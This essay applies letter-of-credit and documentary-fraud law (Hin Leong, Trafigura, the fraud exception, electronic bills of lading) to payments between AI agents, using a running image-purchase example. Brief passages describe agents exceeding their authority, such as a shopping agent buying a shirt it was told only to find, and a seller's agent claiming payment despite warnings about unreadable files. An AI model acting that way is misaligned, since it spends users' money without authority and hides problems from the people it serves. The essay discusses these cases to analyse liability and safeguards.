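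An importer who receives bad coffee at least knows whom to sue. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that legal remedies fail for agents because nobody can sue an agent or compel it to testify. This overstates the problem when a court can reach the agent's principal, but if a seller is known only by a wallet address, the principal may be impossible to find. Even a seller with a known name and address is fairly safe if it has taken only $4,000, since few buyers would spend more than that on a lawsuit to recover it.

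The result is therefore different for the images. Suppose one order in ten from an unknown seller is worthless and the buyer recovers nothing. The buyer doesn't sue, so *L* is zero, and paying first costs it an average of $400 per order. If a model inspects the files for $50 and catches three-quarters of the bad orders, the buyer saves an average of $300 per order before the cost of inspection. Inspection is clearly the better choice here, though it would not be for a ten-cent data request.

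### Ten thousand useless images

Inspection doesn't settle every case, because images can meet every stated condition and still be useless to the buyer. Suppose the images arrive on time, are large enough, and 495 of the 500 sampled labels are correct, but every image is a clean studio photograph. The buyer trains its search tool on them and finds a week later that the tool can't recognise the dim phone pictures that shoppers upload.

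Whether the buyer deserves its money back depends on what the agents said to each other. If the seller's agent knew about the tool and promised that the images would suit it, the seller has broken a promise. If the buyer's agent ordered the wrong kind of picture, the seller has done nothing wrong. *RAILS* describes this second problem, in which an agent makes a valid payment to an honest merchant, receives exactly what it asked for, and still harms its user by having asked for the wrong thing. Under the independence principle, the seller keeps the $4,000 in both cases, and a buyer with a good claim has to pursue it separately.

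Who holds the money during the dispute matters because the other side has to pay to sue. If a lawsuit costs $3,000 and the buyer of the images has a 60% chance of recovering $4,000, it can expect to recover only $2,400 and should give up. A seller with the same odds would also give up if the buyer held the money. A coffee importer with a 60% chance of recovering $200,000 can expect $120,000, which easily justifies a $50,000 lawsuit. "Pay first, argue later" is a fair description of the coffee sale, but for the images the later argument never happens, so whichever side the rule allows to hold the money will probably keep it.

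There is still a decent case for letting the seller hold the money. If a buyer could withhold payment by calling the images useless, it could do so on every order and keep copies of the files. The buyer is also better placed to prevent this loss because it knows its own tool. At 40 cents an image, it could buy 100 for $40 and test them before ordering the rest.

### When the document is the claimant's own word

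The documents in a coffee sale are evidence that someone performed, whereas standby letters of credit and demand guarantees pay out when someone has not performed, and the only document required may be the claimant's statement saying so. The buyer is often the beneficiary, and the seller is the applicant whose bank makes the promise. In *Corporacion De Mercadeo Agricola v. Mellon Bank International*, the bank had issued a standby for up to $963,000 to back a contract for 30,000 metric tons of rice. To collect, the beneficiary had to present its own signed statement that the other company had not performed.

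Under the ICC guarantee rules, the beneficiary must normally state how the other party is in breach, but the guarantee can exclude this requirement. The guarantor doesn't check whether the statement is true. According to the ICC's *A commentary on URDG 758*, the parties must intend that the beneficiary will claim only if there has been a default, although the beneficiary can collect without showing one. A dishonest beneficiary of a demand guarantee only has to write a false statement, whereas an exporter that ships nothing has to forge a bill of lading or find someone who will issue a false one.

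Businesses accept this risk because the beneficiary wants money at once, without having to prove its case first. *Itek Corporation v. First National Bank of Boston*, decided by the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit in 1984, shows how badly this arrangement can go. Itek had agreed in 1977 to make $22.5 million of optical equipment for Iran's war ministry, which was to pay $4.5 million in advance. Iran's Bank Melli gave the ministry guarantees that the ministry could call with a written request. The Boston bank gave Melli standby credits, payable when Melli certified that the ministry had required it to pay.

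After Iran's government fell in 1979, the United States suspended Itek's export licence. Itek cancelled the contract in March 1980 under a clause that also released its performance guarantee. Nine days later, Melli demanded about $3.4 million. The First Circuit upheld an order blocking payment under the fraud exception. The court recognised that one purpose of such credits is to leave the money with the beneficiary while the parties argue. But Itek could get an order only if it had no adequate way to recover the money by suing, and the court accepted that suing in Iran would be futile.

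Courts rarely order a bank not to pay. In the High Court's *CR Construction (UK) Company Limited v Barclays Bank Plc* (2026), a contractor had agreed to build 634 homes in Manchester for about £117 million. Its employer demanded £2,475,441 from Barclays under a performance bond, for damages it said the contractor owed. The contractor replied that the employer was already withholding a larger sum from it. The judge refused to stop the bank from paying. Under the bond, a certificate from the employer, apparently countersigned by the employer's agent, was conclusive evidence of the debt, and the contractor did not allege fraud.

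The bond described itself as "a guarantee and not an indemnity", which would normally help the contractor, but the clause about the certificate mattered more. The judge also thought that the agent would not be expected to countersign the certificate unless satisfied that it was correct, so there was at least a limited outside check on the employer's claim. By the time of the hearing, a bank in Hong Kong had paid Barclays under a counter-guarantee, and the contractor's parent company had repaid that bank. Gowling WLG's *TCC confirms stopping a bond call is still nearly impossible* explains that the dispute over the debt itself should be resolved under the construction contract.

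*Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes something similar for agents. The seller's agent posts collateral, the buyer pays a premium, and an underwriter compensates the buyer if the task fails. The danger is in how the parties define failure. Suppose the image seller posts $4,000 that the buyer can claim just by stating that the seller defaulted. An honest seller delivers, receives its $4,000 payment and then loses its collateral. The buyer has $6,000 worth of images for nothing, and the seller has lost the $2,500 it spent making them. The payoffs are the same as if the buyer had never paid, so the guarantee has recreated the problem it was supposed to solve.

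The parties can reduce this danger by requiring a countersignature from someone the buyer doesn't control. They can also require the buyer to name the specific breach. This does little to stop a determined liar, but it gives the seller a definite claim to disprove if it can find a court to hear the case.

### Programs that pay automatically

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and release it when certain conditions are met. In an example from *The Agent Economy*, one agent deposits payment for a computation, another submits a cryptographic proof that it has finished, and the program checks the proof and pays. The paper describes the program as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court at once.

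As a payer, this program is even more independent than a bank. It has no customer relationship to protect, and the buyer's bankruptcy doesn't matter to the seller because the program already holds the money. *SoK* (2026) reports tests of agent escrow in which an objective check prevented all 12 invalid payments and stopped the operator from directly rejecting conforming work.

But nobody can stop a program from paying unless its programmers have provided a way to pause or reverse it. The First Circuit could uphold an order against a bank in Boston, but with a program that no one can stop, a judge can only act against people, for example by ordering them to return the money. English courts closely guard the certainty of bank payments, and according to Hill Dickinson's *Court highlights autonomy of letters of credit under English law* (2024), they may even set aside foreign orders that threaten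 it. They still make an exception for clear evidence of fraud known to the bank, which a program does not do by default.

It also lacks the waiver that makes letters of credit workable. A program with the same strict conditions and no waiver function would have refused most of the presentations in Mann's sample, though the buyers were willing to pay on almost all of them. In the tests in *SoK*, the basic escrow still allowed a job to be completed after its expiry date if money remained in escrow, whereas an exporter cannot make a valid presentation under an expired credit. Developers can add some of the missing controls. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) describes an escrow contract from Coinbase and Shopify that has functions for cancelling and refunding payments and lets the buyer reclaim held money once the hold expires.

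*Smart contracts* (Mik, 2017) makes a more general objection using the vending machine, which technical writers often cite as an early smart contract. The machine reliably exchanges a drink for a coin, but it can't carry out most of the other terms of the sale, including any warranty that the goods are fit for their purpose, even if its owner prints them all on the front. The buyer of the useless images has the same problem. It could write "suitable for shop search" into the order, but those words couldn't affect the payment unless the program had some test of suitability.

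### Separating the contract from the documents

The best argument for adopting independence is that the image seller must spend $2,500 before it is paid. Spending that money is sensible if payment depends on conditions the seller can read beforehand, but much less so if the buyer can reopen the whole bargain afterwards. Independence also means the payer doesn't have to understand search tools or work out which agent said what during the negotiation.

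However, the importer accepts the arrangement partly because it can sue later, which many buyers of agents' work can't do. Without that remedy, the buyer bears the loss from anything it left out of the conditions. Agents that place orders quickly for users who have described their needs loosely will probably leave out a lot.

Much of this objection applies to Article 5, which tells banks to look only at documents, rather than to Article 4, which keeps the bank out of the sales contract. Agents can adopt Article 4 without Article 5. A program could open the image files, count them and run a test both agents had agreed on, without reading the contract or processing complaints. The seller would still know in advance what would earn the $4,000.

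Banks already check a few facts themselves. Under Article 7 of the ICC guarantee rules, a guarantor normally ignores a condition that doesn't specify a document to prove it, unless the guarantor can check the condition against its own account records or an index named in the guarantee. It can check these easily and without anyone's opinion, and the same is true of the width of an image. If the buyer can also turn its worry about the search tool into a test, such as a minimum score on 200 phone pictures that both sides have agreed on, useless images would fail before the seller was paid. If it can't, the payer must either leave that risk with the buyer or let an evaluator judge the work, which would make the seller's payment depend on someone's opinion again.

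## Documentary fraud and the fraud exception

Anyone who can produce the right documents can easily cheat a payer that ignores the underlying deal. The main legal protection is the fraud exception, which judges have kept narrow. Whether it justifies withholding payment can depend on what is false, who falsified it and who is asking for the money.

### Five ways for documents to mislead

| What is wrong | In the coffee sale | In the image order |
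|---|---|---|
| Forged document | The exporter signs a bill of lading in the carrier's name | The seller writes an inspection report in the named inspector's name |
| Genuine document, false contents | The carrier signs for sealed containers of "coffee" that hold sawdust | A storage company signs for 10,000 "labelled images" without opening the files, which are blank |
| True documents, defective goods | The beans are of the stated grade but taste of diesel, and no document covers taste | The images meet every condition, but the buyer's search tool can't use them |
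| One cargo, several lenders | The exporter borrows from two banks against the same coffee | The seller borrows from three lenders' agents against the same unpaid $4,000 |
| Collusion with the issuer of the document | A warehouse manager signs for coffee he knows isn't there | The seller's principal secretly owns the inspector |

Different kinds of fraud call for different checks. A bank can expose a forged bill of lading by asking the carrier whether it issued the bill, and a program can do so by testing a digital signature. Both checks will pass if the carrier really did sign but the container holds sawdust instead of coffee, so someone has to open the container. A bank whose coffee is real but already pledged to another bank needs a register of who has lent against what. If the issuer is colluding in the fraud, it will repeat the lie when asked. Coffee beans that taste of diesel may not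 involve fraud, unless the exporter knew about the taste and lied.

### Hin Leong's imaginary oil sales

Hin Leong was a major Singapore oil trader, founded by Lim Oon Kuin in 1973. HSBC had agreed to advance the company money against its invoices. Hin Leong would send the bank a signed request, the sales contract, the invoice and some proof of delivery, such as a bill of lading. The bank would pay at once, and the buyer would later pay the invoice into Hin Leong's account at HSBC.

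In March 2020 the bank paid out $56,065,852.74 for a sale to China Aviation Oil and $55,803,699.87 for a sale to Unipec. Nobody at the trial disputed that both contracts and all their supporting documents were fictitious (Hoo 2026, *Lim Oon Kuin and another matter v Public Prosecutor*). The buyer in such an arrangement doesn't normally know that the seller has raised money on the invoice, so the bank would not ordinarily have asked China Aviation Oil or Unipec about the sales, although either could have exposed the fraud with one email.

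The Singapore Police Force (2024) announced Lim's sentence for cheating HSBC and instigating forgery. In March 2026 the High Court upheld the conviction but cut the sentence from 17½ years to 13½ (South China Morning Post, *Singapore court reduces oil tycoon OK Lim’s prison sentence to 13½ years*). The judge took account of his age and the money he had repaid (Malay Mail, 2026). Hin Leong's collapse caused creditors losses of up to $3.5 billion (GTR, *Commodity trader loses appeal in Singapore LC fraud case*).

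The method of forgery was simple. In a related case, *Winson Oil Trading Pte Ltd v Oversea-Chinese Banking Corp Ltd*, Chong (2024) quotes statements from a contracts executive at Hin Leong. He said the bills of lading reached him already stamped "First Original", "Second Original" and so on, with the company stamp of the carrier, Ocean Tankers. He said he knew that a ship's master or agent normally signs such bills, but he signed them on Lim's instructions, scanned them and sent the scans to the other party.

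### Steel sold to Trafigura as nickel

In the fraud against the commodity trader Trafigura, companies linked to the businessman Prateek Gupta sold it containers of supposed nickel that were at sea and bought them back later at a higher price, so Trafigura was in effect lending against the cargo. Trafigura's claim concerned 107 cargoes, for which it paid about $500 million. The bills of lading, invoices and insurance certificates all listed high-grade nickel, but most of the containers held stainless steel or other cheap material. Trafigura ended up with 91 of these cargoes and sold nearly all of them for just under $10 million, about 2% of what it had paid.

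The judge in *Trafigura v Gupta and others* (Saini, 2026) found that Gupta conceived the fraud after a period of honest trading in 2018. Gupta had noticed that Trafigura would not discover what it was financing as long as it did not inspect the cargoes and his companies kept buying them back. The judge rejected Gupta's defence that two Trafigura traders had proposed the scheme to him, and cleared both traders.

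There had been warning signs. The customs codes were not the ones for nickel. Trafigura's finance staff wrote in September 2020 that the voyages were strangely long and that Gupta's companies paid surprisingly high interest. A bank had once asked why it was financing two nearly equal quantities of the same brand travelling in opposite directions. But Trafigura held the original bills of lading, so it thought it could collect valuable metal if anything went wrong. As one manager put it, "no one is really digging too much". The judge did not think these signs showed that Trafigura knew about the fraud, but they do show how people can become less curious about the goods when they hold a document that seems to provide security.

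Citi, which financed Trafigura's purchases, pressed for inspections in October 2022. Gupta's side agreed to let an inspector it chose examine two cargoes, but objected when Trafigura insisted on appointing the inspector. Indian authorities had already penalised its preferred firm for false declarations, and the judge concluded that Gupta's side had planned to obtain a false report. On 9 November 2022, Trafigura had containers opened in Rotterdam and found what appeared to be carbon steel. According to GTR's *In-depth*, this was its first inspection of shipments it had financed since 2018. Removing, inspecting and resealing a container takes a week or two, a minor inconvenience compared with losing $500 million.

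GTR's *Trafigura says Gupta defence funded by Abu Dhabi royal* reports that the court has since put the damages at just over $700 million and that the trial judge refused Gupta permission to appeal. In June 2026, as it tried to collect the money, Trafigura accused Gupta's wife in a Dubai court of hiding and disposing of assets that may have come from the fraud, according to allAfrica's *Ile Maurice* (2026).

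### The same metal for thirteen banks

Other companies also claimed some of Trafigura's cargoes. Trafigura paid $6.6 million for two shipments of nickel, but another trader also held bills of lading for them, and the carrier concluded that it had never issued Trafigura's bills. When Trafigura asked the shipping line Maersk to deliver three more cargoes, it learned that another company had presented what appeared to be original bills for the same containers.

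The Chinese company Dezheng Resources did this on a larger scale with metal stored at the ports of Qingdao and Penglai. Between November 2012 and May 2014 it raised 12.3 billion yuan (about $1.78 billion) on fake warehouse receipts and certificates, according to GTR's *Qingdao fraud probe ends with jail term*. It raised another 3.6 billion yuan from 13 banks by pledging the same cargoes repeatedly, Zawya reports. A bank could not detect the repeated pledging by examining its own receipt, because the evidence was in the other banks' files. A court sentenced the founder to 23 years in prison, and Caixin Global's *Dezheng Founder Gets 23 Years in Prison Over Port Forgery Scandal* (2018) puts the company's fine at about 3 billion yuan.

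A more recent Chinese fraud, worth about $1 billion, also involved people inside the warehouses. Gulf News' *Fake inventories sold* reports that a court sentenced the aluminium trader Chen Xi to life in prison. Several warehouse managers were accused alongside him of duplicating receipts. A lender that called one of those warehouses to confirm a receipt might well have spoken to one of the people who faked it.

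### Who answers for a false receipt

When a carrier's employee signs for goods that never came aboard, either the carrier or the person who relied on the signature has to bear the loss. In *Grant v Norway* (1851), a ship's master had signed a bill of lading for goods that were never loaded. People who had advanced money against the bill sued the shipowners and lost. The court reasoned that a master has no authority to sign for goods he hasn't received, so his false statement did not bind the owners. This protected carriers from masters who colluded with dishonest shippers, but lenders had to rely on the honesty of masters they had neither met nor hired.

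The Carriage of Goods by Sea Act 1992 reversed the rule in the United Kingdom. If the master or someone else with the carrier's authority signs a bill stating that goods were shipped, the carrier can no longer dispute that statement when a lawful holder of the bill sues. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered this change crucial to international confidence in bills of lading. The change also puts the loss on the carrier, which chose the master and can supervise him.

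The 1992 rule doesn't make a carrier liable for a third party's forgery, so it would not bind Ocean Tankers to the bills that Hin Leong forged. The rule is also of limited use with sealed containers, because carriers often write "said to contain" before the shipper's description, acknowledging the container but not its contents.

The same choice arises when a storage company's agent signs for 10,000 image files that never arrived. Under the 1851 rule, the company could answer that it never authorised its software to sign false receipts, and the image buyer would lose its money. Under the 1992 rule, the receipt would bind the company. The 1992 rule is much better for anyone who relies on such receipts, but the Act covers only sea carriage. A buyer that wants the same protection should get the company to agree to it by contract before relying on a receipt.

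### What courts count as fraud

The foundational case on the fraud exception is *Sztejn v J. Henry Schroder Banking Corporation*, decided in New York in 1941. The buyer had ordered hog bristles and alleged that the seller had shipped cow hair and rubbish, obtained a bill of lading and other papers, and presented them through another bank. The court thought that making banks look behind the documents whenever a buyer was unhappy would seriously interfere with business. But it distinguished deliberate fraud from breach of warranty, and was willing to let the bank withhold payment where the goods were worthless rather than just inferior. It also mattered that the issuing bank knew of the allegation before the documents arrived and did not want to pay while the dispute was open, and that the presenting bank had no better claim than the seller.

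In the image order, 10,000 dull photographs would be like poor bristles, and 10,000 blank files would be like cow hair.

Under English law, the fraud exception applies only to a seller that presents material statements it knows to be untrue. In *United City Merchants v Royal Bank of Canada* (1983), the goods left one day after the deadline, and the loading agents entered a false date on the bill of lading. The House of Lords held that the bank had to pay despite the agents' false entry, because the seller believed the date was true.

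Singapore's courts let a bank refuse to pay on a document it knows to be a forged nullity, even if the seller had no part in the forgery. English courts have not accepted this exception. *Beam Technology v Standard Chartered Bank* (2003) concerned an air waybill, a receipt for air cargo, from a freight forwarder that did not exist. The Court of Appeal said that making a bank pay on a document it knew to be worthless "defies reason and good sense".

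Section 5-109 of the U.C.C. is broader still. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Fraud and forgery* (2014), applies if a required document "is forged or materially fraudulent", no matter who forged it. An American bank might therefore have been free to refuse to pay the innocent seller in *United City Merchants*, if the one-day lie was material. The section also applies if payment would help the seller commit a material fraud on the issuer or the buyer, so it can cover a fraudulent sale in which every document is genuine. In Singapore, the fraud must be in the documents.

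Even when there has been fraud, section 5-109 requires the issuer to pay four kinds of innocent claimant:

- a nominated bank that gave value in good faith, without notice of the fraud
- a confirming bank that honoured its own promise in good faith
- a holder in due course, meaning broadly a good-faith buyer, of a bill of exchange drawn under the credit and already accepted for payment
- someone who bought the right to a deferred payment after the bank had taken on that obligation, and who had no notice of the fraud when buying it

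Suppose New York law governs the coffee credit and the bill of lading is forged. If a nominated bank has already paid the exporter $400,000 in good faith, the Hamburg issuer must reimburse the bank and can then recover the money from the importer, which bears the loss. If nobody has paid and the exporter claims payment, the issuer may either refuse or, if it acts in good faith, pay. An importer that wants to be sure of stopping payment therefore has to go to court.

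The court can then stop the payment only if the importer is more likely than not to prove its fraud claim and the person claiming the money is not one of the protected parties. The court must also ensure that anyone the order might harm is adequately protected against loss, and the importer must meet the state's other requirements for an injunction.

### Sellers that prefer not to know

On the afternoon of 27 March 2020, Hin Leong sold Trafigura two shipments of gasoil, of 780,000 barrels each, at the market price plus $2.30 a barrel. Twenty-five minutes later, Trafigura sold the same quantity to Winson Oil Trading at the market price plus $2.35. Winson sold it back to Hin Leong at the same premium less than two hours after that. On paper, Hin Leong had the oil it started with and had lost about $78,000. The trades made little commercial sense as oil trading, but they could have made sense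 as a way to raise cash.

The banks OCBC and Standard Chartered had issued letters of credit to pay Winson for the last leg. *Court of Appeal upholds dismissal of Winson’s claim against OCBC and StanChart* (Pei, 2024) reports that $60.9 million was at stake. Winson did not have the original bills of lading, so it presented letters of indemnity stating that the cargo had been shipped under valid bills. The banks refused to pay because the bills were forged and no such cargo had been shipped.

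Winson argued that it hadn't known this, and that recklessness should not count as fraud under a letter of credit. The Court of Appeal disagreed. As Chong explains, a seller acts fraudulently if it presents a false statement that it knows to be false or does not honestly believe, and a seller that doesn't care whether the statement is true cannot honestly believe it. This definition comes from the 1889 English case *Derry v Peek*. A seller has no general duty to investigate its documents, and carelessness alone is not fraud. But a seller that is aware of a "red flag" must make the checks the circumstances call for and be reasonably satisfied with the explanation.

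Winson had many warning signs. It had seen only copies of the bills' front pages and had no inspector's report. The quantity on one bill changed after the ship had sailed. When OCBC told Winson that no cargo had been shipped on one vessel, Winson did not try to find out why. Instead, it presented documents for the other vessel and, the trial judge found, lied about the reason. Standard Chartered had not sent the refusal notice that UCP 600 requires, so it could not rely on ordinary discrepancies, but its fraud defence still succeeded.

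An earlier decision of the Singapore International Commercial Court had held that recklessness was not enough for the fraud exception. *Letters of Credit* (2024), a case note in the *Singapore Academy of Law Journal*, considered the trial judge's broader view in *Winson* sound in principle. The broader view seems right, since the narrower rule would benefit a seller that left its email unread.

Applying this test to an AI agent is harder. Suppose the storage company's system warns the image seller's agent that 3,000 files are unreadable, and the agent presents its receipt for 10,000 files anyway. The seller's human owner may never see the warning. Saini quotes the rule that the law generally treats a principal as knowing what its agent learned while acting for it, but courts developed that rule for people. The two sides could agree that each is responsible for every warning its agent receives.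 That alone might encourage a seller to use an agent that never looks for problems, so the contract should also list the checks the agent must run before it claims payment.

Under the English rule, a seller's agent would still be paid if it honestly passed on a record that a subcontracted agent had falsified. I expect the American rule to suit chains of subcontractors better, since the seller chose the subcontractor and the buyer may not know it exists.

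### When to stop a payment

Suppose the probability that a claim is fraudulent is *p*. Paying a fraudulent claim loses *L*, and stopping an honest one costs *D*. The expected cost of paying is *pL* and the expected cost of stopping is (1 − *p*)*D*, so stopping is cheaper when

*p* > *D*/(*L* + *D*).

If a fraudulent payment loses the image buyer $4,000 and a wrongful stop costs the seller $400, the threshold is 400/4,400, or about 9%. The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

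| Assumption | *L* | *D* | Stop if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | $4,000 | $400 | 9% |
| The buyer can sue later and recover half | $2,000 | $400 | 17% |
| The stop also leads 100 other sellers to raise their prices by $50 | $4,000 | $5,400 | 57% |
| The seller permanently loses its payment | $4,000 | $4,000 | 50% |
| The stop only delays payment by a week | $4,000 | $8 | 0.2% |

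Courts require a probability of fraud far above 9%. The "more likely than not" test in section 5-109 means more than 50%, which the formula would justify if a wrongful stop did as much harm as a fraudulent payment. Singapore's test for letters of credit is stricter. Chong describes it as requiring a seriously arguable case that the "only realistic inference" is that the seller could not honestly have believed in its claim. If that means something like 90%, the formula would justify it only if a wrongful stop did nine times as much harm as a fraudulent payment.

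Part of the explanation is that sellers value a bank's promise because it is nearly certain to be kept, so each wrongful stop makes other promises less valuable. Buyers can also often sue a wrongly paid seller, which reduces *L*. And a supposedly temporary court order can last a long time. Law360's *Ex-Oil Co. Execs Win Damages Over 10-Year Asset Freeze* reports that two former executives of the oil trader Arcadia won "very substantial" compensation for a decade-long freeze based on an unfounded fraud claim. That case did not involve a letter of credit, but it shows how large *D* can become.

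Accusations are also weak evidence when a buyer loses nothing by making them. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 image orders are fraudulent. All 20 cheated buyers complain, and so do a fifth of the other 980, because complaining delays their bill. Only 20 of the 216 complaints (9.3%) are then justified, barely above the basic threshold. If half of the other buyers complain, the figure drops to 3.9%.

A deposit can fix much of this. Section 5-109 already requires protection for anyone a wrongful order might harm, and an agent payment system could make the buyer deposit $400 with its challenge, which the seller would receive if the challenge failed. If the buyer would recover $4,000 by being right and lose $400 by being wrong, it expects to gain from a challenge only when it thinks the probability of fraud is above 9%, which is the threshold in the formula. The deposit works only if someone can later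 determine reliably whether there was fraud, because a buyer that can win false challenges will keep making them.

The last row of the table suggests that a short pause in payment needs very little evidence. At 10% annual interest, a week's delay on $4,000 costs the seller less than $8, unless it urgently needs the money. Refusing payment permanently should require much stronger proof. A sensible system would therefore let a buyer freeze a payment on modest suspicion, but release the money automatically if the buyer had not proved fraud by a fixed deadline. Without the deadline, the buyer could withhold payment permanently without ever proving fraud.

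The system also needs a rule for lenders that have advanced money against the seller's claim. Section 5-109 would protect many of them if they acted in good faith. Agents could avoid the conflict by barring the seller from transferring its claim until the challenge period ends, but a seller that needs cash sooner would then have to borrow on other terms.

### Electronic bills of lading

A paper bill of lading is useful as security because whoever holds the original can keep it from everyone else. Anyone can copy an ordinary computer file, so holding one doesn't give the same control. In 2017 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Electronic Transferable Records, a template for national laws. Under it, an electronic record can replace a paper bill if a reliable method identifies the authoritative record, protects it from unauthorised changes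 and gives one person exclusive control of it.

The UK's Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023 takes a similar approach. The system must prevent more than one person from controlling the document at once, and a transfer must end the previous holder's control. Other people may read or copy the document, but a copy doesn't entitle them to the cargo.

With records like these, Dezheng could not have handed the same warehouse receipt to two banks. But exclusive control covers only the record, so a dishonest warehouse could still issue two records for the same aluminium and give each bank exclusive control of one. An electronic bill would not have helped Trafigura much either, because it would have given the company secure, exclusive and legally recognised control of containers that held steel instead of nickel.

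Just over 1% of container lines' bills of lading were electronic in 2021, according to the Digital Container Shipping Association, an industry body. In 2023 nine of its members pledged to move entirely to electronic bills by 2030. Zawya reported "so far limited success" in the push to digitise metals warehousing after the Qingdao fraud.

Agents have less old paperwork to replace. The image seller's right to $4,000 could exist as a single record that only one party can control, and a lender's agent could refuse to advance money until it receives that record. This would stop the seller from pledging the payment three times if all the lenders used the same register. The seller could still sell the same "exclusive" images to three buyers, because the files are easy to copy.

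### Forgeries made with AI

Hin Leong deceived a large bank with stamps, a scanner and an employee willing to sign, so a forger doesn't need AI to steal $100 million. AI matters more for small frauds. A forger probably won't spend two days faking documents for a $4,000 order, but might try a thousand such orders if AI cuts the work to two minutes each.

AI-generated forgeries are already appearing in expense claims. AppZen, which sells software for checking such claims, told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that AI-generated receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents it detected that September, up from none a year earlier. The figure is a poor guide to trade fraud, because a restaurant receipt is much easier to fake than a bill of lading that a carrier can deny issuing.

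AI also weakens bank examiners' main test, which is to look for conflicting data. A human forger may well put one weight on the invoice and another on the packing list, but a language model can produce a whole set of documents with no conflicts. Honest exporters often submit documents that do conflict, as the refusal rates show, so a flawless presentation from an unknown seller may no longer be very reassuring.

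The better defence is to verify where each document came from. If the named inspector signs its report digitally, the image buyer's agent can check the signature against a key obtained from the inspector, not the seller. A forged report will then fail however convincing it looks, unless the forger has stolen the inspector's key, but a report that the inspector signed without opening the files will still pass.

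## What a valid record proves and what it leaves open

A genuine signature on the inspector's report shows where the report came from, but it doesn't show that the images are usable, which is what the buyer is paying for. A token is a record, such as a bill of lading, a signed receipt or a recorded approval, that stands in for a fact about performance. An outcome is the state of the world the buyer was paying for. In the image order, the inspector's report is a token, and the outcome is a set of 10,000 images that can train the shop-search tool.

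Relying on tokens because they are cheap to check works well as long as the payer remembers which fact it has checked.

### Six claims about one report

The buyer might want the inspector's report to establish any of six claims. Each failure in the table can happen even when every claim above it is true.

| Claim | In the image order | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship: the named party signed the record | The inspector signed the report | The seller wrote the report and signed it with its own key |
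| Integrity: nobody has altered it | The report still has the inspector's figures | The inspector's signature covers only the first page, and the seller changed 470 correct labels to 495 on the second |
| Uniqueness: nobody can use it twice | The report supports one claim to one $4,000 | The report names no order, so the seller also presents it to another buyer, whose images nobody inspected |
| Process: the stated procedure took place | The inspector drew 500 images at random and checked every label | The inspector let the seller choose the 500 |
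| Conformity: the result meets the acceptance condition | The images pass every test the agents fixed in advance | The labels are accurate, but 300 images are only 800 pixels wide. The inspector checked labels, and the width in the manifest was the seller's own figure |
| Usefulness: the buyer got what it needed | The images train a working search tool | They are all studio photographs, and shoppers upload dim phone pictures |

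A digital signature over the whole file covers both authorship and integrity. Uniqueness also requires, for example, an order number inside the signed text and a register of claims already paid. A program can check all three without opening an image. To establish the process, the buyer must trust the inspector or get technical proof of what ran. Conformity requires evidence about the images themselves, and usefulness also depends on the buyer's tool and its customers' phones.

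Each claim is closer than the last to what the buyer wants, but the claims don't imply one another. Good images can arrive with a forged report, and the set of 9,870 images that failed the count might have trained the tool just as well. Hin Leong's bills of lading failed on authorship, and Trafigura's containers of steel failed on conformity.

Some agent marketplaces already produce records that can be shown to be unaltered but prove little else. *SoK* examined feedback on the first 10,000 identities registered on Ethereum under ERC-8004, a draft standard for agents' identities and reputations. Of the 219 feedback documents it could read, 198 matched the fingerprint recorded on the blockchain, so nobody had altered them. But none of the 219 had a task or job identifier in the fields it checked, so a reader could not tell from those fields which job a review described. Two could be linked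 to confirmed payments from the reviewer to the agent's wallet, but neither contained a fingerprint of the delivered work, and one named the wrong blockchain.

### AP2 and the signed purchase

Google's *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* is a standard for proving that a user authorised an agent's purchase. The original specification does this with signed records called mandates.

If the user is present, the merchant draws up and signs the final cart, which commits the merchant to supplying its contents. The user reviews the cart on a trusted screen and signs it too, typically with a key stored in the device's hardware. The resulting Cart Mandate identifies the payer and the merchant, and records the exact products, price, payment method, delivery address and any refund conditions.

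If the user will be away, the agent drafts an Intent Mandate and the user signs it in advance. The mandate can list products or categories, criteria for choosing among them, permitted payment methods and an expiry time. It can also restate the request in the agent's own plain words, so that the user can catch a misunderstanding before signing. One example in the specification is a request for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The first version of the specification focused on purchases made with the user present and deferred full support for unattended ones.

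A third record, the Payment Mandate, shows the card network and the bank that issued the card that an agent is involved and whether the user was present.

These records can settle some disputes quickly. If a customer denies ordering a pair of shoes, the merchant can produce a Cart Mandate with the customer's signature. If the customer approved $80 and the merchant charged $95, comparing the two figures shows the discrepancy. An agent that bought boots under a mandate for running shoes exceeded its authority. The merchant can submit the mandates as evidence when a customer contests a charge, although the network's rules still determine who bears the loss.

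Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes the kind of dispute that arises without such a link. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer has a record of the order from the user's account, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. The retailer may have accepted a general permission the user gave the agent weeks earlier. If the retailer had required a signed mandate for this purchase, the agent would not have had one.

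The AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. According to Fortune, it would not expressly require evidence connecting the records of all the companies involved.

A mandate still can't show that the purchase was right. Suppose the agent buys tickets in the twelfth row, behind a pillar. The mandate records the request for seats near the stage, but somebody has to decide whether these seats satisfy it. The user may also have signed an accurate restatement of a bad request. If an image buyer authorises "10,000 labelled product photographs for up to $4,000", the mandate is valid even when the agent buys studio photographs the buyer can't use.

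The mandates also cannot show that the goods are satisfactory, because the user signs before delivery. A letter of credit provides more evidence because it requires documents created after performance has begun, such as the carrier's receipt. *SoK*, which assessed a later version of AP2 from April 2026, found that the protocol authorises payment without establishing that the work conforms, and provides no service for accepting or rejecting it. That is a reasonable limit for a payment protocol, but an escrow program that releases money on a valid mandate alone would pay regardless of what the seller delivered.

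### Two histories with the same record

An approval signed after delivery might seem to fill the gap. A short proof in *SoK* shows why it may not. Call the complete settlement record *T*, and let *Y* be 1 if the work conforms to the agreed terms and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the protocol's rules allow two histories, *A* and *B*, for which

*T*(*A*) = *T*(*B*), but *Y*(*A*) = 1 and *Y*(*B*) = 0.

In both histories, the record contains an approval. Because *f*(*T*(*A*)) = *f*(*T*(*B*)), any method *f* that looks only at the record must give the same answer for both and will be wrong about one of them. The record therefore cannot determine whether the approval was wrongful, a result the paper calls transcript non-identification.

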